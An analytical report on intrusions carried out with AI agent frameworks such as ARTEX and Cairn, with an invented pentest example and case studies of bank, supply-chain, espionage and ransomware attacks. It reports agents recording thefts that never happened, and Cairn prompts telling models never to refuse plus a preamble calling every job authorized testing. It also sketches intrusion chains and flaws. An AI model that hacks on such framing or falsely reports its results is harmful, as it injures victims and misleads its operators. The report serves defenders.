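The following invented example shows how a planner, several workers and a shared graph could combine small findings into a serious one. A manufacturer has built a copy of its network for an authorized test and given the testers an ordinary employee account. The testers want to find out whether someone with such an account could become an administrator.

The planner first has a worker map the systems in scope. It then creates five tasks, one each for the supplier portal, the shared folders, the user directory, the public website and the mail server. The website and mail server turn up nothing useful. The other three tasks each produce a minor finding:

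- An error message on the supplier portal reveals the name of the account that runs the nightly backups. A name without a password doesn't let anyone in.
- An old setup note in a shared folder contains a password for the backup system, but not the name of the account it belongs to. The company has several hundred accounts, and trying the password on all of them would probably set off an alarm.
- The user directory shows that the backup account still has administrator rights, which someone granted during a move to new servers and forgot to remove. This is untidy, but harmless as long as nobody else can use the account.

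A tester who reported these separately might reasonably rate all three as low priority, but in the graph each of them links to the backup system. The planner reads the three records together and creates a task to check whether the password belongs to the backup account. It does, so the worker signs in. Another task then confirms the administrator rights and saves the evidence, and the test has reached its objective.

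This combination would be hard to find without the links. If the workers had recorded 40 facts about the network, there would be 9,880 possible groups of three, nearly all meaningless. The links narrow the choice to facts that concern the same system. A person might spot the connection immediately, or might miss it because they read the setup note on Monday and the error message on Thursday.

The whole test takes nine tasks. The table compares one human tester with one framework worker, each doing the tasks one after another.

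| Task | Human tester (minutes) | Framework worker (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Map the systems in scope | 30 | 5 |
| Examine the supplier portal | 60 | 12 |
| Examine the shared folders | 90 | 20 |
| Examine the user directory | 40 | 8 |
| Examine the public website | 60 | 15 |
| Examine the mail server | 45 | 10 |
| Connect the findings | 15 | 1 |
| Try the password | 5 | 1 |
| Confirm the rights and save evidence | 20 | 3 |
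| **Total** | **365** | **75** |

On these illustrative numbers, the human takes just over six hours and the single worker takes an hour and a quarter. Five workers take 30 minutes in total because they examine the five systems at the same time, so that part lasts only as long as its slowest task, the 20 minutes for the shared folders. Of the 335 minutes saved compared with the human, 290 come from doing each task faster and 45 from doing tasks in parallel.

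A sixth worker would help only if the planner could split one of the five tasks. The mapping has to come first, and nobody can try the password before finding it. Five human testers working in parallel could also finish in 160 minutes on the same assumptions, but the manufacturer would have to pay all five, whereas a framework's operator pays for some extra use of a model.

Real agents may be faster or slower than this. *ARTEX Intrusions*, an analysis by the security company Huntress, reports more than 270 commands in an hour in intrusions that involved ARTEX, or about one every 13 seconds. That is fast for a person who has to read each result, though much of the effort could have been wasted. The table also assumes that the agents make no serious mistakes. If they reported ten false findings along with the true ones, a responsible tester might need another hour to sort them out. An intruder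 could skip most of that checking, because they can confirm a password just by logging in with it.

This sort of search could also easily miss some flaws. TrustedSec warns that hours of runtime do not guarantee coverage, and that business logic, the rules a company's processes are supposed to follow, still needs deliberate testing. For example, the portal might let a supplier approve its own invoice. Every request would look normal and every response would succeed, so an agent with no information about the company's rules would have no reason to record a problem.

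Changing the old password, removing the account's administrator rights or deleting the setup note beforehand would each have stopped this path. Spotting the chain is harder for the defender, because the manufacturer has hundreds of other minor findings and nobody knew before the test that these three could be combined.

### Limits of code analysis

Analysts can learn less from a framework's code than from the code of conventional malware, which determines most of what the program does. A framework's code shows that a worker can call a scanner and write to the graph, but a model outside the code determines what to scan and how to interpret the result. The same build may behave quite differently with another model or objective.

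Code analysis also can't show whether real operators used a feature, or whether it worked when they did. For example, CyberStrikeAI includes human oversight, but the code doesn't show whether an attacker reviewed each step carefully, approved everything without reading it, or never opened that part of the console. Similarly, the code may show that a graph can connect three small findings, but not how many intrusions, if any, it has done this in.

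The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 families of ARTEX forks. According to The Hacker News' account of the study, agents changed how they identified themselves with each burst of password guesses and replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. This suggests that blocking a list of known addresses would not be enough to stop them. The number of builds doesn't show how many intrusions took place or how often these tactics got anyone into a network.

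Cisco Talos writes that it has seen frameworks fully automate the attack chain in live attacks. In the same advisory, it predicts that future versions will most likely add autonomous lateral movement, followed by finding and stealing data. If those stages are still to come, the chain it has seen automated must be shorter than the one from reconnaissance to theft.

Huntress found ARTEX "intent IDs" in victims' records from real intrusions. These are presumably labels the framework uses to track what its agents are trying to do. An intruder typing commands by hand would have no reason to include them, so they are good evidence that the framework was involved, though not that it made every decision.

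The other source of evidence is the operators' own databases. The ten that Check Point examined contained the models in use, the operators' instructions and the steps that agents took by themselves, so researchers could follow an objective from the first instruction to the result. This showed them that the agents in the cryptocurrency campaign ran without further prompting and that the thefts they reported had not happened. The sample is small and probably not typical, since it includes only operators who had left their databases open to the internet. More careful operators may supervise their agents more closely and get better results.

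## Intrusions carried out with ARTEX

The first ARTEX attacks to attract wide attention hit South Korean financial companies and came to light on September 30, 2026. In October, Microsoft and CrowdStrike each reported on a campaign by a group with links to China. Microsoft's case involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and CrowdStrike's involved a group it calls Vapor Panda. Investigators could observe all three cases unusually well because the attacker in the South Korean case and Vapor Panda left some of their own files open to the internet, and Microsoft runs the service the ConnectWise intruders were signing in to.

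### The South Korean financial firms

By October 5, the attacks had exposed information on more than 67,000 people at seven firms, according to Park (2026) in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. A day later, Smalley (2026) reported at least 68,000 in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. By October 14, the Financial Services Commission, a national regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

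The FBI's November alert still put the figure at about 67,000 people, a month after the regulator had updated its count. The later count is the better guide to the size of the whole episode, though one person may have several records. It is less reliable as a measure of what ARTEX did, because the regulator was counting "suspected" attacks by AI agents and President Lee Jae Myung spoke of signs of agents in at least some of the attacks. Agents may not have taken part in all of them.

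Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). If the early total of 67,000 is right, about 42,000 people were customers of the other four firms. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual income and loan limits, which can help a fraudster pose convincingly as the bank on the phone. Some of the records in the regulator's count contained resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as national identification.

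CrowdStrike found servers connected with the campaign and described them on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left directories open that held session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI in separate Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so the session histories don't by themselves show that Anthropic's model took part.

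CrowdStrike said the attacker used ARTEX to discover vulnerabilities and compromise specific services. It thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Police didn't know whether the attacker was one person or a group. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry denied knowledge of the attacks.

The firms' defenses also mattered. The regulator reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130, nearly one in four. An attacker who could examine many firms with little effort had a good chance of finding a weak one, even if the agents were no better than a human at breaking into a strong one.

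### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells to managed service providers, which run IT systems for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup service protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. The service needs to read the data it backs up, so each customer approves its access in advance and it then signs in on its own. Anyone who steals the service's credentials can sign in as the service, without a user's password or a user present. A break-in at one supplier can therefore give attackers access to thousands of its customers' data, which is why security companies call it a supply chain compromise.

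Microsoft attributed the theft to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 21, 2026), Microsoft reported that the group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since at least September.

#### A failed attempt at guessing passwords

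Just before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 tried to guess the login details for 327 accounts at eight organizations. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in the four days to October 14. None of the attempts succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* (2026).

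Microsoft found that nearly 98% of the responses to the password guesses were lockouts, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). A locked account normally rejects even the correct password, so only about 3,000 of the guesses had any chance of working. A competent human would have noticed the lockouts and stopped. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests as a sign of an AI agent, but this traffic looks more like the work of a simple script, which an agent may have started and then left running.

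#### From one supplier to many tenants

According to Kapko, the attack on ConnectWise's customers began the next day. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15 and discovered on October 17 that someone had gained access to Cloud Backup's application identities, the accounts the service uses to sign in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) dates that discovery to October 14. The accounts agree that ConnectWise disabled seven application identities and took several services offline on October 17.

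After signing in to some customers' systems, the agents listed users and groups, changed privileged roles and added new credentials to applications the customer already trusted. The new credentials matter most for the cleanup because they would keep working until the customer found them, even if ConnectWise disabled the stolen ones. ConnectWise therefore advised customers to check their Microsoft 365 environments one by one.

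The known damage is mostly disruption. ConnectWise needed at least several days to restore its services and found no sign that anyone had compromised the backup archives. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not show that anyone took data.

Microsoft's evidence about the sign-ins is strong because it keeps the records. The company connected the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from Microsoft's own investigations. The match is good evidence that both sets of attacks came through the same infrastructure, but weaker evidence about who was using it, and for that outsiders have to trust Microsoft's earlier work on the group. Kapko, Greig and Coker don't report how Microsoft told the agents' sign-ins apart from those of ordinary scripts.

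#### What happened at the 2,250 tenants

A tenant is one organization's separate area within Microsoft 365. According to one copy of the FBI's November alert, the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", but a later copy refers to attempted sign-ins. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that some headlines went further than either copy and claimed that an AI agent had "hacked" 2,250 tenants.

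Microsoft, quoted by Kapko, said the framework helped the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". "Reach" is ambiguous but probably means that the group tried to sign in to those tenants, since the rate given is for attempts, and Coker, EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware all read it that way. Microsoft did not say how many tenants the group entered, only that it had found "multiple customer environments" with later activity by the intruders.

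The FBI's later wording is therefore correct, and 2,250 is the number of tenants where the agents tried the stolen credentials. Many of those sign-ins could still have succeeded, because real credentials for a service that customers had already approved were much more likely to work than guessed passwords.

The figure of 2,900 attempts per minute is also doubtful. Kapko gives 2,900 per minute as the peak rate of failed sign-ins during the password guessing that preceded the attack on ConnectWise's customers. The two rates may match by coincidence, or Microsoft may have attributed the failed campaign's peak to the successful one. At that rate, trying each of the 2,250 tenants once would take 47 seconds. An intruder with valid credentials has little need for such speed, since the credentials would still work an hour later unless somebody had noticed.

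#### The three-hour figure

Microsoft found that Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after it first targeted the victim, or at least after the first targeting Microsoft could see.

It is less clear how often the group gained access within three hours. Greig reports "multiple instances", EconoTimes reports several attacks, and Coker writes that the group "often" did so, but none of them gives a number or a typical time. Microsoft added that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", so the three-hour figure describes the faster successes in a campaign that mostly failed. Coker names ConnectWise among the organizations where the group gained privileged access, but that doesn't establish that the group did so within three hours there.

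There is also no human team to compare the three hours with. A skilled intruder who already had a working password for a badly configured cloud account might also finish within that time. The agents' advantage is easier to see in the number of attacks under way at once and in their ability to work through nights, weekends and holidays, which Microsoft noted. For a defender whose staff review alerts the next morning, a three-hour attack is too fast, however long a human would have taken.

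### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike published its account of Vapor Panda on October 29 in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It calls the group "China-nexus", an industry term for a connection to China that doesn't specify who directs the group. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) goes further and describes the attackers as state-sponsored. CrowdStrike treats the group as separate from Storm-0940.

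The group began using ARTEX on October 17, nine days after Autumn-27 withdrew the code. Over the next 11 days, it used a single ARTEX controller against organizations in at least 14 countries. The controller intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target lists and transcripts of the agents' work, so CrowdStrike could read the operator's instructions and what the agents did in response.

#### Targets and confirmed intrusions

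The figure of more than 200 organizations in most headlines counts those targeted. CrowdStrike confirmed that intruders had been active inside nine of them, where they installed BloodAlchemy, a backdoor that lets them return and run commands. It also saw the group targeting at least 12 others by guessing passwords or scanning for credentials. For the remaining 180 or so, "targeted" could mean anything from a scan to an intrusion that CrowdStrike could not confirm. The nine confirmed intrusions, about 4% of the total, are therefore a minimum.

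The press did not always distinguish targets from victims. In *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, Jones (2026) writes that the group compromised telecommunications companies in the United States, the Philippines and Belgium. The Hacker News lists the same companies as targets.

CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely compromise of a third, and the compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). One engagement covered 19 US organizations in fields including semiconductors, defense and nuclear energy. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the press report it summarizes cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

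#### What the operator did

The transcripts contain messages in Chinese labeled "human instruction" and timestamps in China's time zone. The operator told the agents to write web shells, extract administrators' passwords and find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon security software. Between instructions, the agents tried several approaches at once and switched to another when one failed.

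An intrusion at a Greek government entity shows how the work was divided. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, quotes CrowdStrike's description of it:

- The operator gave the agent a directory from the organization's mail server, exported in 2022, that contained authentication keys. The organization had probably not changed the keys since.
- The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's digital pass and read people's mailboxes.
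- In one user's sent mail, the agent found settings for the organization's VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff reach the internal network from outside.
- It combined those settings with a VPN key that, according to the operator, came from an email leak in May 2024, and reached the internal network.

The agent did the searching and linked the settings to the key. Although anyone could download ARTEX, the attack depended on the operator having a four-year-old export and a two-year-old leak, material that very few people had.

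*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) likewise describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, rather than a lone agent moving through a network. The article's title refers to "one" operator, but that is harder to establish, because several people can share a console and CrowdStrike itself wrote of "a small team".

In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is roughly a billion words, but an agent usually sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and each repetition counts again. The total reflects how busy the agents were and what the operator may have paid, but it is a poor measure of how much of the network they explored.

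CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before. Since 2021 the group had mainly targeted governments, think tanks, and energy and mining organizations. With ARTEX it also targeted semiconductor and pharmaceutical companies. CrowdStrike says the framework let the group "pursue a wider target set than manual operations would support", and that its underlying mission hadn't changed. The timing fits this explanation, but new orders could also have widened the range of targets, and the controller's files would look much the same either way.

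### Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere

Reports of other ARTEX attacks give less detail. The Wall Street Journal connected the tool to hacks in Japan. Greig mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions but gives no victims' names, dates or losses. The security company Zscaler reported on October 21 that the attacks went well beyond South Korea and reached dozens of industries in several countries. Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, called the ConnectWise attack "one of many" in a wave that began in early October.

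In September, an intruder broke into the systems of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that finds security flaws and reports them to the owners of the affected systems. The institute identified ARTEX as the tool and said the attack went from initial access to root, the highest level of rights on a machine, in 12 minutes. The attack involved two zero-days, more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. Bot Mutiny cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer for this account and was written without consulting the institute's statement.

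The institute's twelve minutes can't be compared directly with Microsoft's three hours, which include the search for an entry point. The institute measured only from when the intruder was already in, leaving out a search that probably accounts for many of the 450,000 requests.

The institute also attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. It could see that no human would have worked at that pace, but it would have had much more trouble telling whether a person had chosen the institute as a target, or was watching and would have stepped in if the agent got stuck. Vapor Panda's operator appeared in the transcripts, but the institute may have had no similar records.

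### The weaknesses the agents used

Apart from the two Dutch zero-days, most of the published entry points and escalation routes relied on familiar mistakes. The table lists the clearest examples, each with a fix that would have blocked or weakened it.

| Victim | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Greek government entity | Authentication keys unchanged since 2022 | Replace keys regularly, and always after a leak |
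| Pharmaceutical company | A login system that accepted an unsigned statement of who the user was | Reject unsigned statements |
| Another Vapor Panda target | An internal management service that required no login | Require a login |
| ConnectWise customers | A trusted outside application with broad standing rights | Limit the rights and watch for new credentials |
| Dutch institute | Two flaws with no available fix | None at the time |

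At the pharmaceutical company, the agent combined the login problem with a flaw in how servers read XML, a common file format. It then obtained a role that could send commands to thousands of cloud machines, and finally an administrator's account for the whole enterprise. Security textbooks have described each of these weaknesses for years. The agent found them in the same place and combined them in a useful order, much as in the invented example of the backup account.

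According to Coker, Storm-0940 usually guesses passwords, attacks internet-facing applications and adds credentials to trusted applications. In the ConnectWise campaign it used the same methods, but faster and against more organizations.

This is encouraging for defenders because the repairs exist and most are cheap. But an organization that still uses its 2022 keys can no longer assume that capable intruders will be too busy to try them.

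### Whether ARTEX lets beginners do this

The FBI wrote in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated campaigns. President Lee said of the bank attacks that AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills". If they are right, far more people can now break into a bank, which would be a bigger change than any gain in speed.

The two best-documented campaigns show established groups doing more work at once, which doesn't support the claim. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 have both been active since 2021 and were breaking into organizations before ARTEX existed. Vapor Panda's operator knew which passwords to ask for and which machines to avoid, and had old stolen keys to provide.

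The South Korean intrusion is the most likely to have been a beginner's work. The intruder was unknown to CrowdStrike, may have worked alone, and used a free tool with several commercial models, yet still stole data from major banks. The intruder also left session histories on an open server, but this is weak evidence of inexperience because Vapor Panda's controller exposed its files too.

A Reuters report of October 8, which Greig cites, suggested that the suspect may be a 26-year-old from China's cybersecurity field, which points away from a beginner. If so, one trained person did what might once have taken a team. That would still matter a great deal, because trained individuals far outnumber organized groups, and most of these people have never had colleagues to help with a break-in.

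The FBI's claim is plausible. ARTEX accepts objectives in ordinary language, so a person who can't write an exploit can at least start an attack. The published cases are also a biased sample. Microsoft and CrowdStrike spend years tracking state-linked groups and write long reports about them, while a teenager who breaks into a small company with ARTEX may never be reported.

Starting an attack is easier than profiting from one, however. In Check Point's cryptocurrency case, the agents recorded thefts that never happened, and the attacker earned nothing from them. An experienced thief would presumably have checked the first reported theft before letting the agents pursue hundreds more objectives. An attacker who can't tell a real finding from a false one has to rely on what the agents report.

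Public evidence clearly shows that ARTEX lets competent intruders attack more organizations in less time. It is plausible that it also turns beginners into competent intruders, but there is no clear example of this so far. A good example would be an intrusion in which the transcripts show that the operator stole the data without understanding what the agents were doing.

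## Intrusions carried out with Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and other agents

Investigators have also published accounts of intrusions carried out with other frameworks, mostly Cairn, the general problem-solving program that ARTEX's documentation cites as a design reference. As in the ARTEX cases, people chose the targets, agents did most of the work of breaking in, and the weaknesses were usually familiar. Two notable exceptions are a case in which agents found a new flaw and a ransomware attack in which they did most of their work inside the victim's network.

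### Espionage with Cairn

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described the first Cairn campaign on November 12 in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September. They gained access or took data at 10 of them, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). Seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, four worked on human rights or civil society, and three worked on defense or defense policy. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers aimed to collect intelligence for Chinese interests, and it thinks one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign.

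The study appears to rely largely on the framework's own records. Zorz reports the model and typical instructions used in the operations, which the attacker's installation would store but a victim's logs would not. Zorz doesn't explain how Unit 42 obtained this information. Such records are excellent evidence of what the operator asked for and what the agents tried. They are weaker evidence of results, because Cairn itself determines when it has met a goal, and the agents in Check Point's cryptocurrency case recorded thefts that never happened.

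The recorded results include these:

- At an industry standards body, the agents guessed dozens of working passwords. Other flaws let them log in as any customer and control meeting and voting functions.
- At a US teachers' union, a flaw in account creation gave access to more than a million member records.
- At a semiconductor company, a guessed password led to new administrator accounts and a lasting access token.
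- An open registration page for a defense-policy program exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government addresses.

At the standards body, the attackers also overwrote a live ballot document in cloud storage that anyone could change. A spy has little reason to do that, since it could alert the victim. An agent may have been testing whether it could write there.

Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the models refused. Cairn's standard prompts instruct the model never to refuse a task, and the attackers added a preamble in Chinese that described every job as authorized testing. Each operation also produced a file stating that the client had approved the work.

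#### Failures and human help

The agents made no progress against nine of the 19 known targets. The attackers seem to have responded by switching models, trying Pro on targets where Flash had failed. Some operations lasted 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours.

The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but the attacks also relied on earlier preparation. The attackers ran a customized copy of Cairn with a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. When targeting one semiconductor equipment supplier, they gave the agents the addresses of its VPN gateways, along with shared passwords for several sites. Someone had gathered these beforehand, much as Vapor Panda's operator already had the old keys for the Greek intrusion.

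Unit 42 concluded that autonomous AI increased the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. The published flaws support this, as they include default passwords, cloud interfaces open to the internet and old vulnerabilities already listed in public databases. The workload was unusual because perhaps one person made simultaneous attempts on 19 organizations within two weeks.

### The study behind "over 100 organizations"

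In October, several news stories reported many more victims. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) attributed the abuse of Cairn to at least three threat actors. The original study is *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story based on the study, specified that a single Chinese-speaking hacker was behind the 100 break-ins. Among the other hackers Fagerland observed, one stole credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

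Fagerland started from a September report by Gambit Security, which had found Cairn on the server of criminals attacking online marketplaces. Cairn has a web console, so Fagerland used Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to look for consoles that required no login. After setting aside empty consoles, demonstrations and apparently legitimate tests, Fagerland judged more than 20 likely to be malicious. The apparently legitimate testers were also exposing their clients' weaknesses to anyone who found the consoles.

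The largest group of consoles had 14 and held more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The hacker seemed to want lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from it later.

#### How much the hacker did

Claims Journal reports that the hacker "did almost none of the work" and set out the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. That fairly describes the break-ins, but Snorre Fagerland also found signs of extensive automation in how the hacker fed tasks to the agents. One typical task described the targets as real shops in four countries, gave the range of their traffic, and added that a browser automation tool had verified that each would accept an order. Someone had to design that selection process, even if a coding agent wrote the software. A hacker who can do this and has preferred intrusion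 tactics is probably not a beginner.

In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made its server run their commands. Fagerland said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that it was beyond unskilled people who run other people's tools. The FBI says of ARTEX that agents do well against peripheral systems, and this case is an example.

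#### Costs and confirmation

Successful intrusions took about 23 hours on average. NorForge estimated a cost of about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10%, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Those estimates imply a cost of about $50 per break-in. NorForge could not see how much the agents had used their models, so the true cost may be quite different. Even at ten times the estimate, a break-in would cost $500, which would not pay for much of a skilled tester's time.

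NorForge directly verified some of the compromises, for example by finding the attackers' access tools on the victims' sites. Its automated check of hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets from the consoles classified 11% as valid. The rest may have expired, the agents may have mistaken other text for passwords, or the checker may have been unable to test them.

Reuters identified some of the victims from the console data and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack affected a standalone product support site. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins. Although these companies have reputations to protect, their replies show why "hacked 100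 companies" can mislead. A support site may have no connection to the company's internal network, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken from any victim.

### The medical imaging zero-day

Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open consoles and assumed that state hackers know how to secure a dashboard. That seems doubtful, because CrowdStrike later read Vapor Panda's files on an exposed ARTEX controller. Amazon had also already found an open Cairn console in September, whose operator appeared to be linked to China, though not necessarily to the state.

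Amazon's threat intelligence team discovered the console on September 10, two days after the campaign began, and could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the prompts were in simplified Chinese and the clock was set to China's time zone. The "Chinese hackers" in that headline is too definite, because Amazon has only moderate confidence in the link to China, according to *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (IANS, 2026).

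The operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a machine).

#### Nearly a day of failure

The agents spent about 16 hours trying to turn access to a database that required no password into control of the whole server. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) lists half a dozen techniques they tried, including a well-known flaw in another program on the same server and a flaw that let them map part of the internal network. None of the techniques gave them control of the server.

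The agents then collected about 80 real usernames from faculty directories, laboratory websites and research papers. Over more than six hours, they tried over 30,000 username and password combinations on the campus portal, a VPN server and other services, but this also failed.

Amazon counted 148 actions in the 16-hour attempt, or one every six and a half minutes. A human could match that pace for an afternoon, though a single action may have included many requests. The password guessing averaged more than one attempt a second, but conventional software can do that too. The agents' clearest advantage was that they kept changing their approach for nearly a day without stopping or receiving a new instruction.

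#### Eleven minutes

They finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program for annotating medical images. Its upload function did not properly check file names, so a specially chosen name could put a file elsewhere on the server. This type of flaw, called path traversal, is old, but nobody had reported this instance. The agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files of their choice in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the same flaw to run commands with root privileges.

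The headline of Constantin (2026), *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, is accurate only if the time is counted from when the agents began mapping that program. The operator's whole search took about a day, most of it wasted. According to Greig, CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, warned that agents this fast finish before many security teams can manually assess an alert. That is true of the upload flaw, but a defender monitoring logins would have had six hours of failed attempts in which to notice that something was wrong.

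Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. The agents probably discovered it themselves, since the console records show that the operator supplied only addresses and a goal. This is more impressive than what exploit_agent does, the system Google described in November, which works out flaws from published patches. But research software used by a fairly small community has probably had much less scrutiny than a web browser or an operating system, so the case doesn't show that agents like these could find flaws in those.

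#### The operator steps in

The operator intervened in one session, giving the agents a connection into the network of a second university that ran the same vulnerable program. The operator then told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the operator had used the new flaw to get into that network. If so, the operator had recognized that the flaw the agents found would work on another target and reused it, which agents working on one target at a time might not have done.

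Greig writes that Amazon reported the flaw to the program's maintainers, who fixed it. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that no patched release exists. Both can be true if the maintainers fixed the source code but had not yet released a new version. Constantin writes that CISA put the flaw on its list and that the US government told federal agencies to patch it.

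Eyal Sela, who wrote Gambit's September report, told Greig that Cairn is more significant than ARTEX because it is a general problem solver with "no internal structuring for cybersecurity", which makes it less predictable. The medical imaging case fits this view, as the agents worked through very different approaches without a script. But the attackers in Unit 42's study added hacking skills to Cairn, so they seem to have thought that some structure would help.

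### Agents inside the network

The Cairn cases mainly involve gaining access to networks, but in early November the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign in which intruders used CyberStrikeAI after they had access. The victims were education organizations in several countries in Africa and Latin America. According to The Hacker News, the framework let the attackers go from reconnaissance to full domain compromise, meaning control of the network's domain controllers.

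Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the implant, the program an intruder leaves on a victim's machine, "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". An ordinary implant waits for a person to send the next command, but with CyberStrikeAI, an agent can presumably read what the implant returns and choose the next command itself. The Hacker News doesn't report the number of victims or how often a person intervened, so this case provides little evidence about success rates or full autonomy. It does suggest that the autonomous lateral movement Cisco Talos expected from future frameworks already partly existed.

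#### The ransomware attack with an 80-page audit

In September, Unit 42 investigated a clearer example, a ransomware attack on a single company. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an intrusion that used more than 50 catalogued techniques in less than 10 hours.

The attacker entered through a public interface meant for other programs, and an agent mapped the services inside. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords and access tokens that programmers had left there. They used those tokens to get into the system that stored the company's secrets, and took the master credentials. The attacker then used the company's software-building system to steal keys to its cloud accounts. The attacker used those keys to run the company's AI models in support of the rest of the attack, so the victim paid for some of the computing.

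The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. The attempt failed because the company used an ordinary control that protected the main copy of those files against unapproved changes.

Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks to do the same damage. Two weeks of eight-hour days is 80 working hours per person, so the agents' 10 hours would be eight times faster than one full-time tester, and the gain would be larger over the "multiple red teams" (groups of authorized attackers) that Unit 42 has in mind. Part of that gain comes from working without a break. The two-week figure is an expert estimate, and no human team attacked the same network for comparison.

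Unlike the evidence in the Cairn studies, this evidence comes from the victim's side. The attacker also said during ransom negotiations that they had used leading AI models and attack frameworks. An extortionist may exaggerate to frighten a victim, but Unit 42 found independent signs of this, including structured notes passed between agents and simultaneous calls to several models. Unit 42 describes the breach as autonomous, though its diagram shows the human setting objectives and making the consequential decisions. The agents carried out the steps and adjusted them.

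At the attacker's direction, an agent also left an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses the attack had exploited. Clients pay for such reports in authorized tests, but this one may have served to prove how deep the intrusion went and to press the company to pay. The company could use the audit as a list of repairs but would be unwise to treat it as complete, because an extortionist has good reason to leave out ways back in. Unit 42 found that the agents had set up several overlapping ones, including login keys, cloud accounts and settings that restarted the attacker's programs.

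### Other tools, and what researchers can see

Cisco Talos cites Hephaestus, the framework that operators control through Telegram, as an example of a fully automated attack chain. Hephaestus uses outside services, including some that recover scrambled passwords, and an operator can install it on a rented server with a single script. Cisco Talos doesn't name any victims in its advisory or say how many attacks it has seen, so it is unclear how well Hephaestus works.

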